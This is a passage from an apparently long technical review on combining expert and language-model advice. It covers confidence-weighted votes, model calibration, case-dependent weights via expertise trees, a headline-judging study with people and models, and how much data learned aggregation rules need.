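The experiment therefore compared a vote that depended on confidence with a learned rule that effectively ignored it. The result is good evidence that a clinic that has outcome data does not need the experts' stated confidence, but the experiment did not test whether a learned rule could use confidence better than the vote does.

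### Confidence that is highest where the expert is wrong

The noise in both studies was random, so a single confidence report could be far from the truth, but better experts still reported higher confidence on average. Biased confidence can break this link, so that an expert is regularly most confident where their advice is worst. Abels and colleagues left biased confidence for later work.

Such bias could easily have arisen in the 2021 experiment if the experts had reported their own uncertainty. A learning algorithm's uncertainty mostly reflects how much relevant practice it has had. In 2020 the experts practised on the correct task, so more practice usually meant better advice. An expert with a lot of practice on a distorted task would have been confident and wrong. The same could happen to a doctor who has seen hundreds of patients with certain symptoms but learned to misread them.

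Suppose two general practitioners and a surgeon vote on whether patients need an operation, and half the patients do. The surgeon misreads a set of symptoms that half the patients have, but is very sure about those patients and hesitant about the rest. The doctors' errors are otherwise independent.

| | Each general practitioner | Surgeon, when sure | Surgeon, when hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
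| Actually right | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| Weight in the vote | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Weight from past results | 0.85 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

When the surgeon is sure, the surgeon outweighs both general practitioners combined, so the vote is right only 20% of the time. When the surgeon hesitates, the general practitioners win if they agree and the surgeon breaks the tie if they don't, so the vote is right 82.6% of the time. Overall, the vote is right 51% of the time.

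A clinic that ignores confidence does better. The surgeon is right half the time overall, so the surgeon's vote carries no information without the confidence report. The best possible accuracy is then the 70% that either general practitioner achieves alone. EXP4.P+CON should eventually reach about the same accuracy, because the surgeon's poor record will outweigh the high confidence.

Now suppose the clinic calculates the weights from how often the surgeon has been right at each level of confidence. It reverses the surgeon's vote when the surgeon is sure and follows it when the surgeon hesitates. This adjusted vote never outweighs two general practitioners who agree, but it breaks their ties correctly 80% of the time. The clinic is then right 82.6% of the time for both groups of patients.

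The linear version of Meta-CMAB could not learn this rule because it requires multiplying advice by confidence. The rule is also harder to learn than one weight per doctor, because the clinic needs enough past cases at each level of confidence.

A learned rule gains from confidence that is wrong in a regular way, just as it gains from inverted advice. Random confidence would be less useful to it, though it would also harm the vote less. If the surgeon claimed 0.95 for a random half of patients and 0.60 for the others, the vote would be right 60% of the time instead of 51%. But the surgeon would be right half the time at either level, so the clinic could do no better than ignore the reports and be right 70% of the time.

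There is another way to combine confidence with a track record. V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, use confidence to decide how far an expert takes part in each round. An expert with a confidence of 0 sits the round out, and one with a confidence of 1 takes part fully. Afterwards, the method charges each expert

confidence × the expert's loss + (1 − confidence) × the combined forecast's loss

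and lowers the expert's weight according to the charge. A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one. In the example, the surgeon would lose influence faster than the overall record of 50% suggests, because most of the surgeon's mistakes are confident ones.

V'yugin and Trunov prove a fixed limit on the combined forecast's total excess loss over any expert, when each round's excess is weighted by that expert's confidence. For weighted averages of N probability forecasts, scored by squared error, the limit is 2 ln N (about 1.4 for two experts), regardless of the number of rounds. If a heart specialist forecasts only for heart patients and a lung specialist only for lung patients, the combined forecast does nearly as well as each specialist in their own field. The guarantee requires scoring every expert in every round, which is easier for forecasts than for treatments. The weights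 also cannot be negative, so the method can ignore an expert's advice but not reverse it.

### Language models' confidence as a voting weight

Developers already use language models' stated confidence to choose between answers. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that, by default, takes the answer of the agent with the highest stated confidence. This rule relies on confidence even more than a weighted vote does. In the example with the surgeon, it would be right only 45% of the time.

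Confidence helped considerably in one test. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer each question 16 times, then combined the answers by voting. The eight tasks included judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and answering general knowledge questions.

| Weight of each answer | Accuracy |
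|---|---|
| Equal | 73.1% |
| 1, 2 or 3, for "uncertain", "moderately confident" or "very confident" | 75.3% |
| The model's own score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

The scores from 0 to 10 varied more than the three verbal levels, so they could separate answers that the levels treated as equal. Using the scores directly as weights also limits the damage from exaggerated confidence. A score of 10 counts only 11% more than a score of 9, whereas with log-odds weights, a confidence of 0.99 counts about twice as much as one of 0.90. But if a model gives nearly every answer a 9 or a 10, the weighted vote will rarely differ from a simple majority.

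Zhang and colleagues present this test only as an illustration. It used one model, and the equal vote came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gain. But in a separate test on open models, removing the request for confidence did not change accuracy.

A smaller model's confidence did not help identify its correct answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The model answered each question 128 times and estimated the probability that its answers were true. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.47, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had a 47% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.50. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates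 were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers.

Reversing these estimates would have raised the AUROC only to 0.53, so the model's confidence was closer to noise than to the surgeon's regular error. Averaging eight estimates gave an AUROC of 0.61. Sakai and colleagues got 0.70 when they scored each group of eight answers by how closely the answers agreed. A voting method that used this agreement was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a simple majority. So a clinic that can consult the same model repeatedly may learn more from whether its answers change than from its stated confidence. But agreement can also mislead. On one engineering question, the groups that chose a wrong answer agreed more closely than those that chose the right one.

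Training can make confidence more useful. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, started with a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and trained it mainly on mathematics problems. Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

1. Interrupt the model at several points in its reasoning and make it answer immediately, several times at each point.
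2. Record how many of the answers at each point are right.
3. Have a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal state, estimate the chance of a right answer at each point.
4. Reward the model for a correct final answer, with a small bonus if the probe's estimates are higher at points where at least half the answers are right than at the other points.

The bonus depends on the gap between good and bad points, so the estimates do not have to match the true probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared RLCM with GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, and with RLCR, which also rewards the model for stating accurate confidence. The table shows average accuracy across several benchmarks.

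| Training | Source of confidence | Simple majority | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO | Probe | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 68.3% | 67.5% |

Weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points after RLCM but only 0.4 after GRPO, and it lowered accuracy after RLCR, even though RLCR trains stated confidence directly. Wang and colleagues found that RLCR's confidence covered a narrow range, which made it less useful for telling answers apart. The best result came from confidence that the researchers read from inside the model, which users who see only its answers can't do. Zhang and colleagues found that stated and internal confidence often disagree. Across 30 open models, the average correlation between stated confidence and the probability that the model assigned to its answer was only 0.135.

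### Comparing confidence between models

In these three studies, each vote combined answers from a single model. If that model is about equally overconfident in every answer, all its answers gain about the same extra weight and the vote hardly changes. Overconfidence matters more on a panel of different models, because it gives the more overconfident models extra influence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the same test. In a log-odds vote, a stated confidence of 98% gets a weight of 3.89, but 82% accuracy justifies only 1.52. A calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would get 2.20, so the less accurate model would get more weight.

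Some models are underconfident, so a vote weighted by stated confidence would give them too little weight. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that its best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident on all four types of question. It also found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

The clinic can use a track record to correct these differences, replacing each model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy at that confidence level. But GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was between 90% and 100% for nearly all its answers, so the corrected confidence would be almost the same for every answer. The clinic would effectively have one weight for the model, which it could have calculated without asking for confidence.

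Confidence improves on a single weight per model only if it separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this on six leading models with a task about identifying an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers, although average confidence differed reliably between models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than a user's, so it may help to present the answer as someone else's when asking for their confidence.

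Confidence on very hard problems can be exaggerated and still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance of success on each. The estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled than for those it didn't. A learned function could lower all such estimates while keeping their order.

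Any correction of this kind assumes that a given level of confidence always means the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, praise and even irrelevant text in the prompt raised models' stated confidence without bringing it closer to their internal probabilities. A correction learned with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

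## Whether an expert's weight should depend on the kind of case

A doctor's track record is an average over every kind of patient the doctor has treated. A clinic that converts the record into a single weight will trust the doctor too little with some patients and too much with others. There is a middle position between weighted averaging and learning a more general function of the advice: keep the weighted sum, but learn separate weights for each kind of case. The combined rating of a case is then the sum, over all experts, of

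(the expert's weight for this kind of case) × (the expert's rating)

### A bias in only one category

Suppose two doctors vote on whether patients need an operation, and half the patients in each age group need one. The first doctor trained in a hospital with few older patients and often misjudges them. The second doctor is equally accurate with patients of all ages. The doctors' errors are independent, and the clinic sees as many patients under 65 as over. Each weight in the table is the log-odds that the doctor is right.

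| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor is right | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Second doctor is right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| First doctor's weight | 2.20 | −0.41 | 0.62 |
| Second doctor's weight | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the clinic uses one set of weights for all patients, it follows the second doctor in every disagreement and is right 70% of the time. If it uses separate weights for each age group, it follows the first doctor for younger patients and the second for older ones. It is then right 90% of the time for younger patients and 70% for older ones, or 80% overall.

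No function of the two votes alone can beat 70% here. To do better, the clinic needs the patient's age, which Meta-CMAB does not use. Relying on stated confidence instead would work only if the first doctor were aware of the problem.

### How an expertise tree finds the categories

The clinic may not know in advance that age matters. It could also separate patients by sex, symptoms or previous illnesses, and every division leaves fewer past patients for estimating each set of weights. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* proposes an algorithm that starts with one set of weights and divides the cases only where this seems to help:

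1. The clinic begins with one learner, such as Meta-CMAB, for all patients. For each patient, it records a few features that might affect the doctors' skill, the ratings, the treatment, the outcome, and the probability with which it chose that treatment.
2. It lists possible splits, using a fixed number of thresholds for each feature. For age, these might be 40, 65 and 80.
3. For each possible split, it trains one learner on the patients below the threshold and another on the rest.
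4. It estimates how many recoveries each learner would have achieved. A past recovery counts only to the extent that the learner would have chosen the same treatment. As in EXP4, the clinic divides it by the probability of the original choice.
5. It adopts the best split if the two learners together beat the single one. If the single learner would have achieved 600 recoveries and the two would have achieved 330 and 300, the clinic adopts the split.
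6. It repeats the test within each part until no further split helps.

The result is a decision tree with a separate set of weights at the end of each branch. The tree's features can be much simpler than the case itself. For example, a doctor may read a patient's whole history while the tree uses only the patient's age.

A needless split loses recoveries because each learner has fewer patients to learn from. Suppose the recoveries lost while learning grow with the square root of the number of patients. One learner then loses c√T over T patients, for some constant c, and two learners with half the patients each lose 2c√(T/2) in total, which is 1.41 times as much. If the clinic would lose 50 recoveries over 1,000 patients with a single set of weights, it would lose about 71 with an even split. To justify the split, the better weights would have to produce at least 21 extra recoveries, or 2.1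 per 100 patients. Over 100,000 patients, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per 100, so finer categories become worthwhile as records accumulate.

The researchers tested the algorithm on classification problems with 4 or 32 simulated experts and 1,000 decisions. Two features divided the cases into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions. In each region, each expert was randomly honest or adversarial (giving deliberately bad advice). The algorithms had to learn which features mattered.

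With a single region, the expertise tree did almost exactly as well as Meta-CMAB because it rarely found a useful split. With more regions, Meta-CMAB failed to learn, and the expertise tree did better than the other methods that had to find the regions themselves. One of these fitted weights to the 1% or 10% of past cases most similar to the new one, which worked poorly when many irrelevant features affected the similarity measure. Another learned a tree but followed only one expert in each region. Even an "oracle" given the correct regions did worse as their number grew, because each region had fewer decisions to learn from, only about 16 when there were 64 regions.

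A faster version of the algorithm, which never revisits a split, was hurt more by irrelevant features. The full version can undo bad splits but takes much longer to run. The researchers consider the longer running time acceptable when the experts are human, since people also take time to give advice.

The simulation was very favourable to varying the weights. An expert who is honest in about half the regions and adversarial in the rest has an overall record close to chance, so a fixed weight for that expert is nearly useless. Real specialists rarely differ that much from one kind of case to another. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can find categories when they matter a lot, but only data from real experts can show how often categories matter that much.

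### People judging altered headlines

The 2024 study of fake news by Abels and colleagues provides such data from 200 people recruited online. The researchers chose news headlines that compared two groups by gender, ethnicity or age, and made a false version of each by swapping the groups. For example, they swapped men and women in a headline reporting that men were more likely than women to feel better off. Each person rated 48 headlines, half of them altered, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" (0) to "very likely" (1) to be real.

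Men did worse than women on headlines about gender but about as well on the others, and people over 35 did slightly worse than younger people on headlines about age. Participants tended to believe headlines about age and doubt those about ethnicity, whether or not the researchers had altered them.

The researchers then simulated groups of 2 to 36 participants and told each algorithm the correct answer after every decision. In groups of 36, the expertise tree overtook the best member after 24 headlines and Meta-CMAB after 42. Over the whole run, the tree beat the best member in 45% of these groups, compared with 30% for Meta-CMAB. EXP4 and a confidence-weighted vote consistently did worse than the best member.

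The tree also made more splits in larger groups, and in the largest it usually learned separate weights for gender, ethnicity and age. Abels and colleagues suggest that a larger group is more likely to include some people who are especially good at one category. Errors varied significantly with the category and with whether the headline was real when the simple average was used, but not when the tree was used.

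### Language models on the same headlines

*Wisdom from Diversity* repeated the experiment with 18 language models from seven developers. Each model rated the headlines on the same scale, after seeing four examples with answers. All the models were more accurate than the average participant, who scored 0.550. The weakest model scored 0.554, and the best were GPT-4o at 0.721 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.704.

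The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. The researchers drew some models at random and selected others for high scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They fitted the fixed weights by stacking and the case-dependent weights with an expertise tree, and tested both on headlines not used for fitting.

| Group | Simple average | Fixed learned weights | Case-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
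| People | 0.611 | 0.671 | 0.749 |
| Random models | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| Selected models | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.752 |
| People and random models | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.777 |
| People and selected models | 0.678 | 0.772 | 0.813 |

Fixed weights produced the whole gain over the simple average for random models, and 0.084 of the 0.098 gain for selected models. Letting the weights vary with the kind of case added much more when the experts included people: 0.078 for people alone, 0.073 for people with random models, and 0.041 for people with selected models.

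Adding people to random models helped only when the weights could change with the category. With fixed weights, the combined group scored 0.704, almost the same as random models alone. Adding people to selected models helped even with fixed weights, raising the score from 0.738 to 0.772.

The selected model-only groups improved only slightly on the best single model, GPT-4o, which scored 0.721 by itself. Combining it with seven other strong models added 0.017 with learned fixed weights and 0.031 with learned case-dependent weights. The best mixed group beat GPT-4o by 0.092.

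### Why varying the weights helped people more

Changing the weights between categories helps only if different experts are good at different categories. *Wisdom from Diversity* measures how much two judges' errors overlap with the Q-statistic:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of cases both judges get right, N₀₀ the number both get wrong, N₁₀ the number only the first gets right, and N₀₁ the number only the second gets right. Q is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if one judge is never right where the other is wrong.

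Suppose two judges are each right on 60 of 100 headlines. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 16 headlines on average. Q is 0.41 if they are both wrong on 21, and 0.88 if they are both wrong on 30. Q averaged 0.387 for pairs of people, 0.548 for mixed groups and 0.855 for pairs of models. When one model was wrong, another usually was too, so moving weight between models could improve accuracy only slightly.

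The models' results by category support this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the four most accurate models on all three kinds of headline, so a learner that gave them high weights in every category was close to the best it could do. Individual people were much less accurate, but they made different mistakes. The expertise tree could give most of the weight to the models and add the people who were useful for a particular category.

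### The bias that remained

A more accurate group of judges may still favour headlines about one demographic group over those about another. *Wisdom from Diversity* measures this bias by comparing headlines that are either all genuine or all altered, and either all good news or all bad news. It subtracts the average rating for headlines about one demographic group's counterpart from the average for headlines about that group. If a judge gives an average of 0.60 to genuine headlines with good news for White people and 0.40 to genuine headlines with good news for African Americans, the bias is +0.20. A judge who recognised every genuine headline would rate them all 1 and have a bias of zero.

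A positive value shows that the judge is systematically biased, but not why. For example, a judge who knows that White Americans are better off by many measures might use this as a general guide, and so doubt true reports that don't fit the pattern.

The most widespread bias was towards genuine headlines that favoured White people, which all 18 models rated higher, by between 0.06 and 0.33. The table shows the bias that remained after combining the ratings.

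| Group | Simple average | Fixed learned weights | Case-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Random models | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Selected models | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| People and random models | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| People and selected models | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Weighting could not remove the bias from a group of models, for the same reason it cannot remove an offset shared by all the doctors. Every model has a bias of at least 0.06, so every weighted average does too. Varying the weights by category doesn't change this, because all the headlines in the comparison are about ethnicity and so share the same weights. A linear rule could bring the bias below 0.06 only by subtracting some models' ratings from others'.

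Weighting can correct more of the bias in mixed groups of people and models if some of the people are less biased than the models or biased in the opposite direction. With case-dependent weights, the mixed groups had no statistically significant bias.

### How far the headline results can be trusted

There were only 240 headlines, in 120 pairs. With that many independent cases, chance typically moves an accuracy of 0.75 by about 0.03. The difference between 0.701 and 0.703 for random models and the 0.014 gain from varying the weights of selected models are therefore too small to interpret. The gains in groups with people are larger, but each person rated only 48 headlines, or 16 in each category, which is very little data for choosing eight weights per category. Such large gains are therefore surprising and need to be checked with more headlines per person.

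The simple average was also at a disadvantage because it didn't use information about which headlines were real. Both learned methods did, so their lead over it comes partly from having those answers. The comparison between fixed and case-dependent weights is fairer because both methods had the answers. But the expertise tree started with the three categories and only had to learn whether to separate them. A clinic would have to find the right categories itself, which is harder.

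Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones. A newer panel might have less bias to correct, or a different kind of bias. The study also covers only one task.

### Later tests on panels of models

Later work on panels of language models mostly fits the headline study's finding that fixed weights give most of the gain. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used eight small open models to compare pairs of texts. Its method estimates each model's reliability from the comparisons, without human labels, and gives more influence to models whose preferences are consistent. A second version estimates each model's reliability separately for each quality being judged, such as coherence or fluency.

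On summaries, treating the models equally gave a rank correlation of 0.494 with human scores. Using one reliability per model raised this to 0.505, and using a separate reliability for each quality scored raised it only to about 0.506. The results on dialogue were similar. Qian and colleagues conclude that one reliability per model is enough for most purposes. But the qualities are different questions about the same text, so the test does not rule out larger differences in reliability between kinds of text.

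*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the weights change with every example. Six small models each gave a probability to every possible score for a text, and a neural network used these probabilities to set the models' weights. A model that spread its probability over several scores could therefore count differently from one that concentrated it on a single score. The comparison covered ten combinations of data set and scoring scale.

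| Weights | Mean rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.304 |
| Fixed, based on the size and correlation of past errors | 0.341 |
| Different for each example | 0.383 |

The gain was statistically significant over equal weights but not over fixed weights. When the researchers added six combinations, the example-specific weights beat the fixed ones in only 9 of 16, by an average of 0.025. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.78, which left little to gain from choosing between them. On one dialogue data set where the correlation was especially high, the fixed weights did better.

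The network also chose the weights from the models' own scores, not from a description of the text. In the two-doctor example, this would be like adjusting the doctors' weights based on how sure they seemed, without looking at the patient's age. This method could detect the first doctor's weakness only if that doctor's answers looked different for older patients.

A test with more recent models found a large gain from fixed weights. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast yes-or-no events. Douven fitted a logistic regression, with one weight per model, to 160 earlier questions and tested it on 94 later ones. The regression had a mean squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple average. A neural network that could also learn interactions had an error of 0.264, though it was slightly better at ranking likely events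 above unlikely ones.

The simple average did worse than always answering 50%, which would have given an error of 0.25, so part of the regression's gain probably came from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. But the regression also ranked events better than the simple average, with an AUROC of 0.633 compared with 0.498. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights. Models with more independent errors tended to have larger weights, positive or negative, whereas individual accuracy made little difference. Douven did not test whether the weights should differ between, say, political and scientific questions.

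### Whether people still add something

The strongest evidence for case-dependent weights comes from groups that include people, and none of these later tests repeats that comparison. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and model judgements but assumes that each person's pattern of errors is the same for all cases. Its method works without known correct answers, which an expertise tree needs to test its splits.

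Adding people's predictions to a strong model's can reduce accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions in a forecasting tournament about business ventures had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best human's predictions lowered this to 0.67, and a combination of all the people and models also did worse than Gemini alone. The researchers used standard rules without learned weights. Similarly, mixed groups in the headline study beat GPT-4o only with learned weights.

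Combining people and machines without learned weights looks better when compared with a group of people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a rule that accepts a person's decision if a machine agrees and brings in more people only if they disagree. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. Its advantage depends on the machine being at least as good as the people and on how much their errors overlap.

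That overlap may grow as models improve. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate model forecasts tend to be closer to the combined forecasts of people. If the same is true of headlines, people would add less to a panel of current models than they did to one that included GPT-4o, and varying the weights by category would also help less.

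## How many scored decisions a learned function needs

A learned function has weights to estimate, and with few past outcomes the estimates can be so poor that the function does worse than a simple average, which has no weights to estimate. This is the main objection to learning how to combine advice, and the evidence for it comes mostly from economic forecasting.

### The forecast combination puzzle

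In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out which weights minimise the error of a combination of two forecasts. If both forecasts are right on average, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the best weight for the first forecast is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second forecast gets the rest. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors, and small mistakes can matter a lot. Suppose two doctors have typical errors of 0.10 and 0.20, with a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If the clinic estimates the correlation at 0.7, it gives the more accurate doctor a weight of 1.18, and if it estimates 0.9, it gives that doctor 1.57. With 20 past cases, the estimate would be at least that far off about one time in five.

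Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, note that simple averages often did better than estimated weights even in Bates and Granger's own paper. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used up to 73 predictors per country and found that the most successful combinations, such as the mean, reacted least to each forecast's recent performance. They named this the *forecast combination puzzle*, because weights based on past performance ought to help. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reviewed more than 50 years of research and found broad agreement that simple combinations are hard to beat.

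The usual explanation is estimation error. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations and a new look at an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They also supported the common advice to ignore the correlations between forecasters and base the weights only on each forecaster's own past errors, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

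Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out what happens when the weights are themselves uncertain. The combination of two forecasts equals the second forecast plus w times the difference between them, so any error in w is multiplied by their disagreement. If w is independent of the forecasts, this adds

variance of w × variance of the difference between the forecasts

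to the variance of the combination. If w is not independent of them, the combination can also be biased, even when both forecasts are unbiased.

Claeskens and colleagues then simulated two forecasts a million times in each of several settings, using 30 observations to estimate the weights. The table shows the error variance in two of the settings.

| Best weights | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Estimated, using correlation |
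|---|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Far from equal | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

Using the correlation made the combination 3% to 4% worse than equal weights when the two forecasts were about equally good, but up to about 15% better when one was much better. Ignoring the correlation never made it more than about 1% worse than equal weights, and still captured most of the gain when the forecasts differed in quality.

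Estimation error may be only part of the explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also points to changes in the economy, which make weights fitted to old data unreliable. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual statistical tests rarely detect a difference between two combinations of the same forecasts unless their weights are very different. If so, a test that finds no significant gain from weighting is weak evidence that there is none.

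### The cost of each coefficient

A short calculation shows roughly how much data a learned function needs. Suppose the clinic estimates a single recovery rate from T outcomes, and the random noise in each outcome has variance s. The expected squared error of the estimate is s/T. If the clinic instead estimates a separate rate for each of d equal groups of patients, each estimate uses only T/d outcomes, and its expected squared error is s × d/T. Fitting d coefficients by ordinary regression costs about the same, even if the inputs overlap as doctors' ratings do:

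extra squared error ≈ s × d / T

A learned function beats the simple average once this added error is smaller than g, the reduction in squared error that the best coefficients would achieve over the simple average. It therefore needs more than s × d/g scored decisions.

For a yes-or-no outcome, s is at most 0.25. Suppose the best coefficients would reduce the mean squared error of the predicted chances from 0.020 to 0.015, a gain of 0.005. At the maximum s, the function then needs 0.25/0.005 = 50 scored decisions per coefficient for this gain to offset the error from estimating the coefficients.

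| Inputs to the function | Coefficients | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from 4 experts | 4 | 200 decisions |
| Advice from 16 experts | 16 | 800 decisions |
| Advice and confidence from 16 experts | 32 | 1,600 decisions |
| The same, plus the product of every pair of inputs | 528 | 26,400 decisions |

The last function has 32 inputs and 496 products. After 1,000 decisions, it would have to reduce the squared error by 0.132 to break even, which is possible only if the simple average is typically off by more than 0.36. A clinic that multiplied each expert's advice only by that expert's own confidence would add 16 products instead of 496 and break even after 2,400 decisions. Using separate weights for different kinds of case also increases the number of coefficients. Four experts and four kinds of case require 16 coefficients, as many as 16 experts with fixed weights.

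At break-even, the learned function does only as well as the average on new decisions and has not yet made up for its early losses. If a clinic with four experts switched to fitted weights after ten patients, later gains would not offset those losses until about patient 900. The clinic can avoid most of the losses by using the average until the fitted weights have predicted outcomes better than the average has.

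The calculation makes several simplifications:

- **Many more decisions than coefficients.** If the inputs are normally distributed, the exact cost is s × d/(T − d − 1). Fitting 16 weights to 20 outcomes therefore costs 1.33, not 0.20, and the result is worse than answering 0.5 every time.
- **Unrestricted weights.** Elliott and Liao count one coefficient fewer because their weights must sum to one. With four experts, this lowers the break-even point from 200 to 150.
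- **Independent cases and stable experts.** If the doctors change after every 500 patients, the clinic never has more than 500 useful outcomes.
- **The same gain in every row.** Extra inputs should increase the possible gain, though nobody knows in advance by how much.
- **Squared error as the goal.** A clinic that only has to choose the better of two treatments may need more or fewer decisions than this.

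### Why large biases need less data

A gain of 0.005 is plausible for experts who are all fairly good. Elliott and Liao studied such a group, the economists who forecast US economic growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The economists' errors had similar variances and were positively correlated in every pair. Elliott and Liao compared equal weights with estimated weights on new data for 6,648 groups of three economists who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters. Equal weights did better in about half of the groups. Elliott and Liao also proved that when forecasters are this similar, the largest gains over averaging them all come from dropping some and averaging the rest.

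Systematic bias can make the possible gain much larger. In the earlier example of ten experts who all rate treatments about 0.17 too high, subtracting the offset reduces the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. If the clinic keeps equal weights and fits only an intercept, the correction starts to lower the expected error after about nine patients.

A bias that affects only some patients takes longer to correct. Suppose the doctors overrate treatments by 0.20 for the one patient in ten who has certain symptoms. Removing this error reduces the mean squared error over all patients by 0.004, so adding a coefficient to correct it improves predictions only after about 63 patients. This assumes the clinic already knows which symptoms matter. If it has to test dozens of symptoms, some will appear to matter by chance, and it will need many more patients.

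This helps explain why learned functions have sometimes done well with little data. Douven's regression combined 15 models and was fitted to 160 past questions. Estimating its weights and intercept was expected to add about 0.025 to the mean squared error, but the regression's error was still 0.072 lower than the simple average's. In simulations with large biases, Meta-CMAB needed only about 100 decisions to outperform the best expert. The simple average won on the emotion ratings, where four weights had to be learned from only about 20 rounds.

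The forecast combination puzzle is a strong argument against fine-tuning the weights of similar experts, but a weaker one against correcting large, regular biases. The explanations of the puzzle by Claeskens et al. and by Elliott and Liao assume that every forecast is right on average, which rules out constant offsets and inverted advice.

### Learning a function of any shape

So far the clinic has chosen the shape of the function and estimated only its coefficients. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, asked how many past cases it would take to learn the best function without choosing its shape in advance. In their model, each of n experts sees one of m possible signals, such as a test result, and reports the true probability of an event given that signal. The aim is to learn a function whose predictions have a mean squared distance of at most ε from those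 of the best function.

Leaving out constants, Lin and Chen proved that no method can guarantee this with fewer than

m^(n−2) / ε

cases. With ten possible signals, each additional expert multiplies the bound by ten, so going from four experts to 16 multiplies it by a trillion. The number is so large because the experts' signals can depend on one another in any way, and the clinic has to learn what each combination of reports means.

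If the signals are independent once the outcome is known, about 1/ε² cases are enough, however many experts there are. The form of the best rule is then known, and only the base rate has to be learned. The rule multiplies the odds from all the reports and corrects for the base rate, which every expert has already taken into account. In the earlier example of two doctors with independent tests, two reports of 0.8 combined to 94% because half of all patients needed an operation. If only one patient in five needed one, the combined chance would be 98.5%, because each doctor would have needed stronger evidence to reach 0.8.

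Neither result covers systematically biased experts, because every expert in the model reports the true probability given what they know. With biased experts, the clinic would also have to learn a correction for each one, which means estimating at least one more number per expert. Panels of language models are unlikely to qualify for the easier case because their errors are strongly correlated.

A linear function avoids the exponential growth by ignoring most of the possible patterns. Little evidence so far supports more flexible functions. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, neural networks generally combined forecasts better than linear methods did. But the tests used fewer than ten data series, and the researchers who ran them may have picked those series because the networks did well on them.

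Past studies may also have been too small to test learning fairly. Lin and Chen list four well-known studies with only 24, 69, 87 and 100 outcomes. At 50 decisions per coefficient, even 100 outcomes would be enough to estimate only two weights.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

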